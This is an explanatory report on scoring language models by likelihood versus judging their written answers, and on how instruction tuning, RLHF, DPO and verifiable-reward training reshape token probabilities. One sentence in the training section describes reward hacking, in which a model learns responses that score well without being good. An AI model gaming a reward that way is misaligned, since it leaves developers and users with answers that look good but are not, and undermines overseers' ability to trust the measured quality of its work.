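# Evaluating chat models: likelihood scoring and written answers

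## What are base models, chat models and likelihoods?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given some opening words, it computes how likely each possible next word is, and it can write by adding one word at a time. Researchers can therefore test a language model in two ways. They can ask it a question and judge the answer it writes, or they can supply candidate answers and measure the probability it assigns to each.

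Reading probabilities suited the models of around 2020, which only continued text. The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude have had further training, and they converse, hedge and sometimes refuse to answer. Testers still read probabilities from these models when those are available, partly because it takes little compute and leaves no prose to judge. But the answer a model gives the highest probability can differ from the one it writes.

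### Tokens and the next-token distribution

Language models operate on tokens, which are words or parts of words (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Common English words are mostly one token each, while text in other languages tends to break into smaller pieces. For example, the German title of one of Einstein's papers has 12 words but 27 tokens. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, *From Tokens to Agents*, 2026).

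A language model takes the text so far, called the context, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1 and are called the next-token distribution. To write text, the model adds a token to the context, computes a new distribution, and repeats. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. Once "all" is added to the context, "the" has a probability of 0.77.

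### From tokens to the probability of a string

The probability of a longer string follows from the chain rule of probability: multiply the probability of the first token by the probability of the second token given the first, and so on to the end. Products of many small numbers soon become unmanageably tiny, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a prompt x and a string y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

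log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This sum is the log-likelihood of the string. Log-likelihoods are negative because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, and a string is more likely when its log-likelihood is closer to zero. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion and a log-likelihood of −22.3 (this report uses natural logarithms throughout).

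Suppose a model receives the prompt "The capital of Australia is" and assigns the probabilities below. The figures are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Continuation | Probability of each token | Probability of the string | Log-likelihood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.51 | 1.7 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 0.15 | −1.90 | 6.7 |
| the city of Canberra | 0.10, 0.20, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.0153 | −4.18 | 2.8 |

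The wrong answer "Sydney" is about ten times as probable as the correct answer "the city of Canberra", in large part because it is shorter. Each additional token multiplies the string's probability by a number below 1, so the probability tends to shrink exponentially as the string grows (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, *Semantic Uncertainty*, 2023).

Perplexity, in the last column, adjusts for length by averaging over tokens. It is the exponential of the negative mean log-likelihood per token. For "the city of Canberra", that is exp(4.18 / 4), or 2.8. A perplexity of 3 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had faced three equally likely tokens at each step, so lower is better. Perplexity is usually used to measure how well a model predicts a long stretch of text unseen in training. Because the average runs over tokens, perplexities from models with different vocabularies can't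 be compared directly. In the table, perplexity ranks "the city of Canberra" ahead of "Sydney", reversing their order. Neither order is inherently correct. Kuhn and colleagues remark that averaging over tokens has done well in practice but has little theoretical justification so far, and testers have devised several scoring rules that treat length differently.

The tester supplies the string to be scored, and the model may never write it. The 0.85 for "Canberra" in the bottom row is its probability after the words "the city of", which this model would rarely produce by itself. The 0.60 is the probability that the continuation *begins* with "Canberra", so it includes "Canberra, which lies inland" and every other text with that opening. The probability that the model writes "Canberra" and then stops is 0.60 multiplied by the probability that the next token is the special one that ends a text.

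### Greedy decoding and sampling

To generate text from a model's probability distributions, a decoding method picks a token at each step. This method is separate from the trained network. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest probability, so the same prompt yields the same text every time. Barolo notes that this text tends to be repetitive. Greedy decoding can also miss the most likely string overall. For example, if the top first token has a probability of 0.6 but its most likely successor has only 0.3, the pair has a probability of 0.18, whereas a first token at 0.4 followed by a token at 0.9 has a probability of 0.36.

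Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the Australian example, "Canberra" is four times as likely as "Sydney" at temperature 1, sixteen times as likely at 0.5, and twice as likely at 2.

A hundred greedy runs of the example would all give "Canberra". A hundred samples at temperature 1 would give about sixty continuations that open with "Canberra" and about fifteen that open with "Sydney", even though the model and its probabilities are the same. A single written answer is either one draw from the distribution or the result of a rule applied to it, and a tester who collects only greedy answers won't learn from them that "Sydney" had a 15% chance.

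### One prompt, two models

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A chat model is a base model trained further to answer users. This further training includes instruction tuning, which uses pairs of instructions and good responses, and usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes the model more likely to produce responses that people prefer.

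In *Lecture 1*, part of a course on RLHF, the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert gives a base model and a chat model the same opening, "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, continues with George W. Bush and then carries on as if writing a list of officeholders, adding who governed Florida that year and that John McCain was a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on that base model, replies with a complete sentence that names Bush as the president in 2006, then gives the dates of his two terms.

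The gap can be wider with questions and requests. Jurafsky and Martin, in the 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, repeat an example from early work on GPT in which the prompt asks the model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The model responds with another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, the model instead continues the sentence in English, saying that the dog crossed the road. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, report that base models given a question tend to repeat it, invent further questions, add background, or give answers that people find incoherent or unhelpful.

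Such continuations are sensible predictions. On a web page, "What is the capital of Australia?" may well be part of a quiz, followed by a question about New Zealand. A different context can lead the model to answer. Jurafsky and Martin write the prompt as "Q:", then a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, then "A:". Lists of questions and answers are common in training text, so a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin". The difference between base and chat models has also narrowed. Lambert adds that base models are becoming more flexible as developers improve the mix of training text and add another stage, midtraining, before chat training.

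Chat models don't need "Q:" and "A:" because they learned their own format in training. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's software for running language models, stresses that a chat model, too, only continues a sequence of tokens. The model receives the conversation as one string, in which special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking. The chat template is the pattern for building that string. For a question about Australia, the string might consist of a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model's response starts at the next token.

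Templates differ even between models trained from the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B both come from Mistral-7B, but they use different markers. According to Hugging Face, these models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. If the tester leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a chat model may extend the user's message instead of replying to it, much as a base model would. The tester can also write the first words of the assistant's turn, called a prefill, which the model then has to continue.

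The template affects likelihoods because it is part of the context x in the formula above. A chat model gives "Canberra" one probability after the bare words "The capital of Australia is", another at the start of an assistant's turn, where "The" or "Australia's" might be a more natural opening, and another after a prefill such as "My answer is". A chat model's reported log-likelihoods are therefore incomplete without the exact context.

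### A string and what it says

The formula gives the probability of one exact string, but a tester nearly always cares about what the string means, and many strings can mean the same thing. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "the city of Canberra" are the same answer to the question, but each has its own probability.

Kuhn and colleagues put this into a formula. If c is the set of all strings that share a meaning, the probability of the meaning is the sum of the probabilities of its members:

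p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), over all strings s in c

They show the effect of the sum with two imaginary models that answer a question about the capital of France. The first assigns 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "Rome" and 0.1 to "London". The second assigns 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". If each string is counted separately, the two models look equally uncertain, because both have an entropy (a measure of how widely a distribution spreads) of 0.94. If the strings are grouped by meaning, the second model has 0.9 on the right answer, and its entropy drops to 0.33.

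Nobody can carry out the full sum for real responses, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens. Kuhn and colleagues therefore sample a few answers and group them with a second, smaller language model, which counts two answers as equivalent only if each implies the other in the context of the question. On 300 hand-labelled answers, the grouping was right 92.7% of the time for one set of questions and 95.5% for another. The method works well for short factual answers, but it needs both written answers and a judge of what they mean to get from the probabilities of strings to the probability of a meaning.

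Tests with fixed answer options have the same problem. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a question that asks what someone should use to submerge himself in water, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the obvious answer to a person, but a language model spreads its probability over every possible string. Much of it may go to "Bathtub", which is correct but not on the list, leaving little for the rare phrase "Whirlpool bath". Wording alone can change which option ranks highest. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" but "U.S. of A." below it.

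*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition from unlisted strings cannot change the model's choice when their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the Australian example, the gap between "Canberra" and "Sydney" is 0.45, and all other strings together have 0.25. Even if all of that belonged to Sydney under other names, Sydney would reach only 0.40. The problem is serious when the listed options hold a small share of the probability, which can easily happen with a chat model because it has many polite ways to begin a reply.

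### What a tester may want to know

People test models for different reasons, and a good test for one purpose can be a poor test for another. Some want to know whether a model has learned a fact, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A bad written answer is weak evidence that it hasn't, because the prompt may be at fault. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a base model could produce the right answer, a Chihuahua, once its response had begun with "Thank you for asking! The". OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly describes RLHF as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone.

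Others want to know what the model will write for its users, which can't be determined just from what it has learned. Jurafsky and Martin give an example of training data in which a user asks how to embezzle money, and the training favours a refusal over a response that begins with fake expense reports. A model can retain everything it learned about expense reports after such training, so a developer deciding whether to release it needs to find out what it writes with the template and decoding method that users will encounter.

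Barolo mentions token probabilities as one measure of a model's confidence, but the example of two imaginary models answering about Paris shows that these probabilities can mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model can also write that it is "fairly certain" or "90% sure", but this is text like any other and need not match the computed probability.

The interpretation of the invented figures for Australia depends on what they are used for. In a test of knowledge, the model gets full marks because "Canberra" is much more likely than the alternatives. If the figures are used to forecast what users will read, they imply that about fifteen in a hundred continuations will open with "Sydney" at temperature 1. As a measure of confidence, 0.60 is too low because it leaves out "the city of Canberra" and every other wording of the same answer.

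## How does training turn a text predictor into an assistant?

Developers turn a base model into a chat model in several stages, together called post-training. OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, and reused its methods for ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate responses that people had written. It then trained a second model to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce responses that the second model scored highly.

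Each step makes some strings more likely and others less likely. The first step makes strings more likely if a person wrote them, and the last does so if people would probably like them. Developers have since added a stage that makes strings more likely if a program has found their answers correct.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, keeps the base model's next-token training and changes only the text, which now consists of prompts and good responses in a chat template. Developers usually count only the response tokens. If xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ its response and |yᵢ| the number of tokens in that response, training minimises the loss

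L = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) / Σᵢ |yᵢ|

This is the logarithm of the responses' perplexity. The prompt is part of the context, but the model isn't scored on predicting it, because it is meant to answer questions rather than write them.

In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) measured the average log-probability per token of prompts and responses from Tülu-v2, a large mixture of instruction data, before and after tuning models on that mixture. The averages for responses hardly changed in the Gemma and Llama models, even though the models had trained on those responses; Mistral-7B was an exception. The prompts became less likely, even though the loss leaves them out.

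An average over hundreds of tokens can hide a large change in the few that determine how a response opens, so a model's behaviour can change a lot while the average stays stable. The fall in likelihood for prompts affects how to interpret a chat model's perplexity on the kind of text users write. Worse perplexity may only reflect that the model is no longer trained to predict that text.

Chatterjee and colleagues also trained 525 models with different loss weights on prompt and response tokens. The usual weights, zero for prompts and one for responses, never gave the best average score in any of their 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best weights beat them by 6.55% on average. This overstates the gain, because they picked the best of 35 weightings after seeing the scores, but the usual weights still seem to be used more out of convention than because they work best.

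InstructGPT offered an early sign that a model's answers can improve even when the likelihood it gives to good human answers does not. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, going through the data 16 times. The model was overfitting after the first pass, as measured by its loss on demonstrations outside the training set. Since that loss reflects the likelihood of the human answers, choosing a stopping point by likelihood would have meant stopping there. But further passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the tuned model's answers.

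### Learning what people prefer

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an expert one. They also argue that imitation isn't enough, because a language model should be able to describe a misconception that half of all people believe without asserting it in half of its answers. Comparisons let people penalise a response even if it is common in the training text. Lambert (2025) adds in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that instruction tuning trains a model towards one particular response, token by token, whereas preference training rates whole responses and includes examples of what to avoid.

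To use the comparisons, developers train a reward model, which reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). It is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with a new final layer. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the numbers to people's choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.5 gives 0.62 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The probability depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

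For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted their choices with 72% accuracy, or 70% for contractors whose rankings were not used in training. A reward model therefore predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor did. But it had learned the preferences of some 40 people working under OpenAI's instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues say these are not the same as human values in general.

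### Reward minus a penalty

In the last step the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). If nothing held the language model back, it could drift towards odd text that happens to score well, because a reward model is only reliable on the kind of text it has seen. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the instruction-tuned model from which this step starts. With q for the model in training and p for the reference, the objective for a prompt x is to maximise

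E[r(x, y)] − β KL(q ‖ p)

E is the average over responses sampled from q. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log q(y | x) − log p(y | x) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move apart. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

This objective has an exact solution, which shows what the training does to likelihoods. Define a new distribution t by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by whatever number makes the results add up to 1:

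t(y | x) = p(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log t(y | x) − β log p(y | x) + β log Z(x). Put this into the objective and the terms with log p cancel, which leaves

β log Z(x) − β KL(q ‖ t)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The second is never above zero, and it reaches zero only if q equals t. So t is the best possible q, and the log-likelihood of a response after ideal training is

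log q(y | x) = log p(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

A chat model's log-likelihood for a response is thus the response's log-likelihood under the reference model, plus a term for how much the raters would like it, minus a constant for the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the effect as tilting the reference model towards high reward. The tilt can make an improbable response much more likely, but it can't raise a probability of zero. At β = 0.1, an extra reward of 1.4 is enough to offset a response being a million times less probable than another under the reference model. Real training only approaches this solution, because the algorithm learns from a limited number of sampled responses.

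### The same answer in other words

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. The reference model answers "Canberra." with probability 0.9 and "Happy to help! The capital of Australia is Canberra." with probability 0.1. The terse response has a reward of 0 and the courteous one has a reward of 0.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this difference in reward means that raters mildly prefer the courteous response, choosing it in 62% of comparisons.

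With β = 0.1, the terse response keeps its weight of 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9. The courteous one gets 0.1 × exp(5) = 14.8. Dividing each by their sum, 15.7, gives shares of 0.06 and 0.94.

| | Terse response | Courteous response |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After training, β = 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| After training, β = 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| After training, β = 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The log-likelihood of "Canberra." has dropped from −0.11 to −2.86, yet the model gives the same answer with the same certainty. In the terms of Kuhn and colleagues, the probability of the meaning is still 1. How much the probabilities of the individual strings change depends on β, a setting that the developer chooses and that is unrelated to any fact about Australia.

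The same formula applies when raters reward content. If the first response had been wrong and the second right, the same rewards would have produced the same probabilities of 0.06 and 0.94. A tester who sees only that probability has shifted from one string to another can't tell whether the model's style or its answer has changed.

### What InstructGPT's raters preferred

Ouyang and colleagues judged InstructGPT mainly by its written answers. Contractors compared responses to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Contractors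 who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not simply learned the particular tastes of the contractors who trained it.

Some of the improvement was in content. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But its scores fell on several public benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, a decline that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They reversed much of this decline by adding training updates that raised the log-likelihood of the original training text, and raters liked the responses just as much.

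OpenAI also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN, a collection of standard language-processing datasets rewritten as instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to that model 78% of the time. Classification and question answering, the benchmark tasks that are easiest to score automatically, made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

### Preferences without a reward model

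PPO is expensive and can be unstable, because several models have to run at once and one of them must keep writing new text. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same solution by a shorter route. They start from the equation for the reward that appeared in the derivation above, with the language model q in place of t. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z(x), which nobody can compute in practice, cancels. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

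L = −log σ(β log [q(y⁺ | x) / p(y⁺ | x)] − β log [q(y⁻ | x) / p(y⁻ | x)])

The developer can minimise this loss on a fixed set of comparisons, much as in instruction tuning. Each update raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the change is larger for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. In the Australian example, the two log-ratios after training are 2.24 for the courteous response and −2.76 for the terse one. Their difference times 0.1 is 0.5, the reward gap that matches a 62% preference.

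In DPO, the reward for a response is the change in its log-likelihood, apart from the scale and a constant. The loss depends only on the difference between this change for the preferred response and for the rejected one. It can therefore be the same whether the preferred response becomes more likely while the rejected one doesn't change, or both become less likely, even the one people chose, and the rejected one falls further.

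Lambert says that DPO had little influence for some months after it was published in May 2023, until developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. It then became a standard part of open pipelines, and the comparisons no longer had to come from people. In *Olmo 3*, a report on a family of models with fully public training data, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) took the preferred response in each pair from a strong model and the rejected response from a much weaker one. Their own model had little left to learn by copying the strong model's responses, and training it to imitate them lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. Training it to prefer those same responses over the weak ones raised the score to 72.9.

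### Rewards for checkable answers

For some tasks, a program can check whether a response is right, so training doesn't need a model of human preferences. Ettinger and colleagues compare math answers with known solutions, run code against test cases, and use simple functions to check whether a response follows instructions such as a length limit. The reward is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lambert and his colleagues named this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in 2024.

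A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's score is its reward minus the group's average (the original version also divides by the group's standard deviation). If two of eight responses are right, each right one scores 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the tokens of the right responses more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the prompt provides no training signal, so Ettinger and colleagues discard the group.

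Every token in a response gets the same score, whether it is part of the answer or just incidental wording. Phrases that happen to appear with correct answers can therefore become more likely too.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with its R1 model in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, directly from a base model, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model because such models are open to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to give responses that score well without being good.

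Researchers disagree about whether post-training teaches a model anything or only changes how it presents what it already knows. Lambert quotes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge as a base model and then learns which format to use with users. If this were right, nearly all changes in a chat model's likelihoods would be changes of style. Lambert rejects it, partly because base models trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then do better on a wide range of reasoning tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, stresses that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. Both can be true, because if a base model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, reinforcement learning can reinforce that success, and if the model then solves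 it ninety times in a hundred, more than its style has changed.

### Pipelines in 2025 and 2026

Newer pipelines follow roughly the same order of steps as InstructGPT, but they rely less on human comparisons and use models for much of the writing and judging.

| | InstructGPT (2022) | Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) | DeepSeek-V4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage | About 13,000 prompts, with responses by people | About 2.3 million examples, with responses mostly by other models | Separate fine-tuning of specialist models |
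| Source of preferences | Human rankings for 33,000 prompts | 200,000 pairs of responses from a strong and a weak model | A model that grades responses against rubrics |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO with a reward model | A variant of GRPO with programs and a model as judges | GRPO for each specialist |
| Final stage | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation of the specialists into one model |

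Ettinger and colleagues found that the stages complement each other. On a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1 after the supervised stage. Adding DPO alone brought it to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone to 71.9, and both to 74.1, though each figure comes from a single run. Other developers leave stages out, and according to *What Broke & Why*, work on reasoning and agents often skips preference training entirely. The order can also vary within a model family. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that the Olmo 3 model for ordinary chat started from an instruction-tuned reasoning model, not the base model. Commercial developers rarely go through the stages just once. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers using RLHF in production keep updating the preference data and the reward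 models.

Many developers have also dropped the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Ettinger and colleagues call this common practice and report that it did not destabilise their training. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty only limits how far the model can follow a faulty reward and does not correct the reward itself.

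Without the penalty, the formula for the tuned log-likelihood no longer holds. If every correct answer earns a reward of 1, a model that always writes "Canberra." scores the same as one that always writes the polite version, or one that mixes the two in any proportion. The reward therefore doesn't determine the probability of each wording, which depends on the starting model and the answers sampled during training.

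*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes yet another way of setting the probabilities. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding. It then trained a single student model to minimise a weighted sum of its divergences from them:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ KL(q ‖ eᵢ)

In this formula, q is the student, eᵢ is a specialist and wᵢ is that specialist's weight. The student writes a response, and at each token, training compares the student's whole next-token distribution, over more than 100,000 possible tokens, with the relevant specialist's. The student learns how much probability to give every alternative, including those that neither model would write. If a specialist's training has moved probability from "Canberra" to "Happy", the student copies that shift along with the answer.

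## What does that training change in the probabilities?

When a developer releases both a base model and the chat model trained from it, researchers can compare the two models' next-token distributions at every position in the same text. Lin and colleagues did this in 2023 with Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They collected the chat model's greedy answers to 1,000 requests. For each token of an answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer up to that point, then checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

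They call a position unshifted if the chat model's top token also ranked first in the base model, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower. For Llama-2, an average of 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal, which leaves 7.8% shifted. Across three pairs of models of this size, they report a slightly lower shifted share of 5% to 7%. Two of the three chat models had gone through instruction tuning but not RLHF.

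The shifted tokens mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and the start of "Remember". In an answer about the Chihuahua, the tokens for the breed's name, weight and length were all unshifted. The base and chat models' predictions also became more similar as an answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the token the chat model produced was on average among the base model's top five, and late in an answer the base model could give it a probability close to 1.

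This design makes agreement more likely because the base model predicts each token from the chat model's preceding words. After "Thank you for asking! The", for example, it is continuing a polite answer that the chat model began. Ranks also don't show how much a probability changed, since a token can rank first in both models with a probability of 0.3 in one and 0.99 in the other.

A few shifted tokens can still account for most of an answer's log-likelihood. Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of 94 tokens in a 100-token answer, and 0.01 to each of the other six. The log-likelihood is −32.5, and the six tokens account for 85% of it. A few polite words can therefore make a chat model's answer very unlikely under the base model.

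### How many ways a response can continue

To measure the spread of the whole distribution, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, which is the effective number of next tokens open to a model at each step. For a prompt x and responses Y of N tokens,

B(x) = exp(H(Y | x) / N)

H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole responses. A model that chooses evenly among four tokens at every step has a branching factor of 4, and one that always writes the same response has a branching factor of 1. The formula resembles the one for perplexity, but it describes text that the model itself generates.

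Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor from 50 sampled responses, mainly with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Chat models typically had branching factors two to five times lower than those of their base models. The gap was largest at the start of a response, where the branching factor could be 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the chat model. If those values held for five tokens, the base model would have about 250,000 effective openings and the chat model between two and three.

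In base models, too, the range of likely next tokens narrows as the model writes, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When the researchers replaced a model's own text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. So this general narrowing probably explains some of the agreement that Lin and colleagues observed later in responses, and the clearest effect of chat training is at the start.

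Instruction tuning and DPO both reduce the branching factor, and which reduces it more varies by model. In a story-writing test, instruction tuning lowered it by 42.3% in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO lowered it by 25.6% and instruction tuning by 14.9%.

A narrower distribution makes the output depend less on the decoding method. On science and mathematics questions, looser sampling settings lowered the accuracy of the Llama 3 70B base model from 78.0% to 63.5%, but lowered its chat version's accuracy only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Accuracy falls more in smaller chat models, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which dropped from 63.0% to 50.5%.

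### Likely openings and correct answers

Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, tested whether an opening that a chat model strongly prefers leads to better answers. They made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct begin its responses to school mathematics problems with each of the 20 most likely first tokens in turn, then let it complete each response normally.

The top-ranked first token had an average probability of 0.653, and the twentieth had 0.000013. Responses that began with the top-ranked token were correct 87.69% of the time, compared with 85.41% for the twentieth. The choice of first token can thus change a response's log-likelihood by almost 11 while changing accuracy by about two percentage points. These tokens are typically words such as "First", "Let" and "To", which contain no information about the solution.

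Kim and No compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 4 31B. The base model spread its probability for the first token more widely, and its accuracy fell when it had to start with a lower-ranked token. The chat version put nearly all its probability on one token, but its accuracy hardly depended on which token came first. In this pair, training made the probability of the first token a worse guide to the quality of the answer.

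The comparison doesn't show which training stage caused the change. But in a separate experiment, the probability of the most likely first token rose steadily during reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewards a common opening whenever a correct solution follows it.

### Choosing at random

A request for a random number has no best answer, so a model that follows it perfectly would give every number the same probability. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) computes each integer's probability under the model exactly instead of estimating it from samples. It multiplies the probabilities of the integer's tokens by the probability that the model then stops, which keeps "1" separate from the first digit of "17", and adds the results for the spellings with and without a leading space.

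Ansari compared the probabilities that 15 base models and their chat versions gave to the numbers from 1 to 30. For each model, Ansari measured the total variation distance from a uniform distribution, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely. The base models saw two worked examples, and the chat models' replies were prefilled with "Answer: ", so that a number should come next.

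All 15 chat models were less uniform than their base models. The distance from uniform rose least in SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260, and most in Gemma 3 4B, from 0.135 to 0.966, where the maximum is 0.967. The chat version of Gemma answered 17 with a probability of almost exactly 1. Common decoding settings that discard unlikely tokens added little to the distance, so the concentration is in the models' own probabilities.

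The favourite number differs between models, and a chat model's favourite can't be predicted from its base model. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B gave its highest probability, 0.178, to 17, while the chat version gave 0.993 to 15. Most chat models shared some tendencies, such as almost never choosing 1 or a multiple of 10. The base models gave the multiples of 10 roughly the probability they would have if all numbers were equally likely.

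The reward-tilting formula does not explain this loss of randomness by itself, because if raters like 17 and 23 equally, ideal training leaves the ratio of the two numbers' probabilities unchanged. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar loss in a version of Mistral 7B. That model's public description mentions instruction tuning but no RLHF, so preference training isn't necessary for the loss.

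Jang and colleagues ran most of their tests on GPT-4o, which answered 42 in 78% of 200 requests for a random number from 1 to 100. When the prompt called for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the model answered A every time. Across five such targets, the average distance between the requested distribution and the answers was 0.52, and the best of seven alternative prompts reduced it to 0.43. When they asked the model to write out the distribution as probabilities, the distance was 0.03.

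The model's ability to describe the distribution is weak evidence of deeper knowledge, because the prompt had already specified it, but it does show that the model understood the request. A higher temperature would not have fixed the answers. On some targets, the log-probabilities of the top two answers differed by 14. Getting a 70/30 split from that gap would take a temperature of about 17, and the highest available setting was 2.

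The problem grew with each stage of OLMo 2's training, with the average distance rising from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. More training does not always increase the distance. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trillions of additional tokens of ordinary pretraining, scored 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model it started from and 0.540 for the chat version. But all three base models tested did badly on targets with five unequal options.

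### Does training change only the style?

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and later training teaches it the format of its answers. This would explain why the probabilities of most tokens hardly change. Much of the evidence comes from making base models act like chat models with little or no training. A 2023 study used 1,000 training examples. Lin and colleagues did no training and instead put some general instructions and three example answers in a chat model's style in the prompt. In their tests, strong base models prompted this way matched or beat their chat versions.

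Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) observed in *Nudging* that a base model and its chat version tend to choose different next tokens where no token has a high probability. In their method, a large base model writes all but a few words of the response. A much smaller chat model supplies the next word whenever the base model's top token falls below a set probability.

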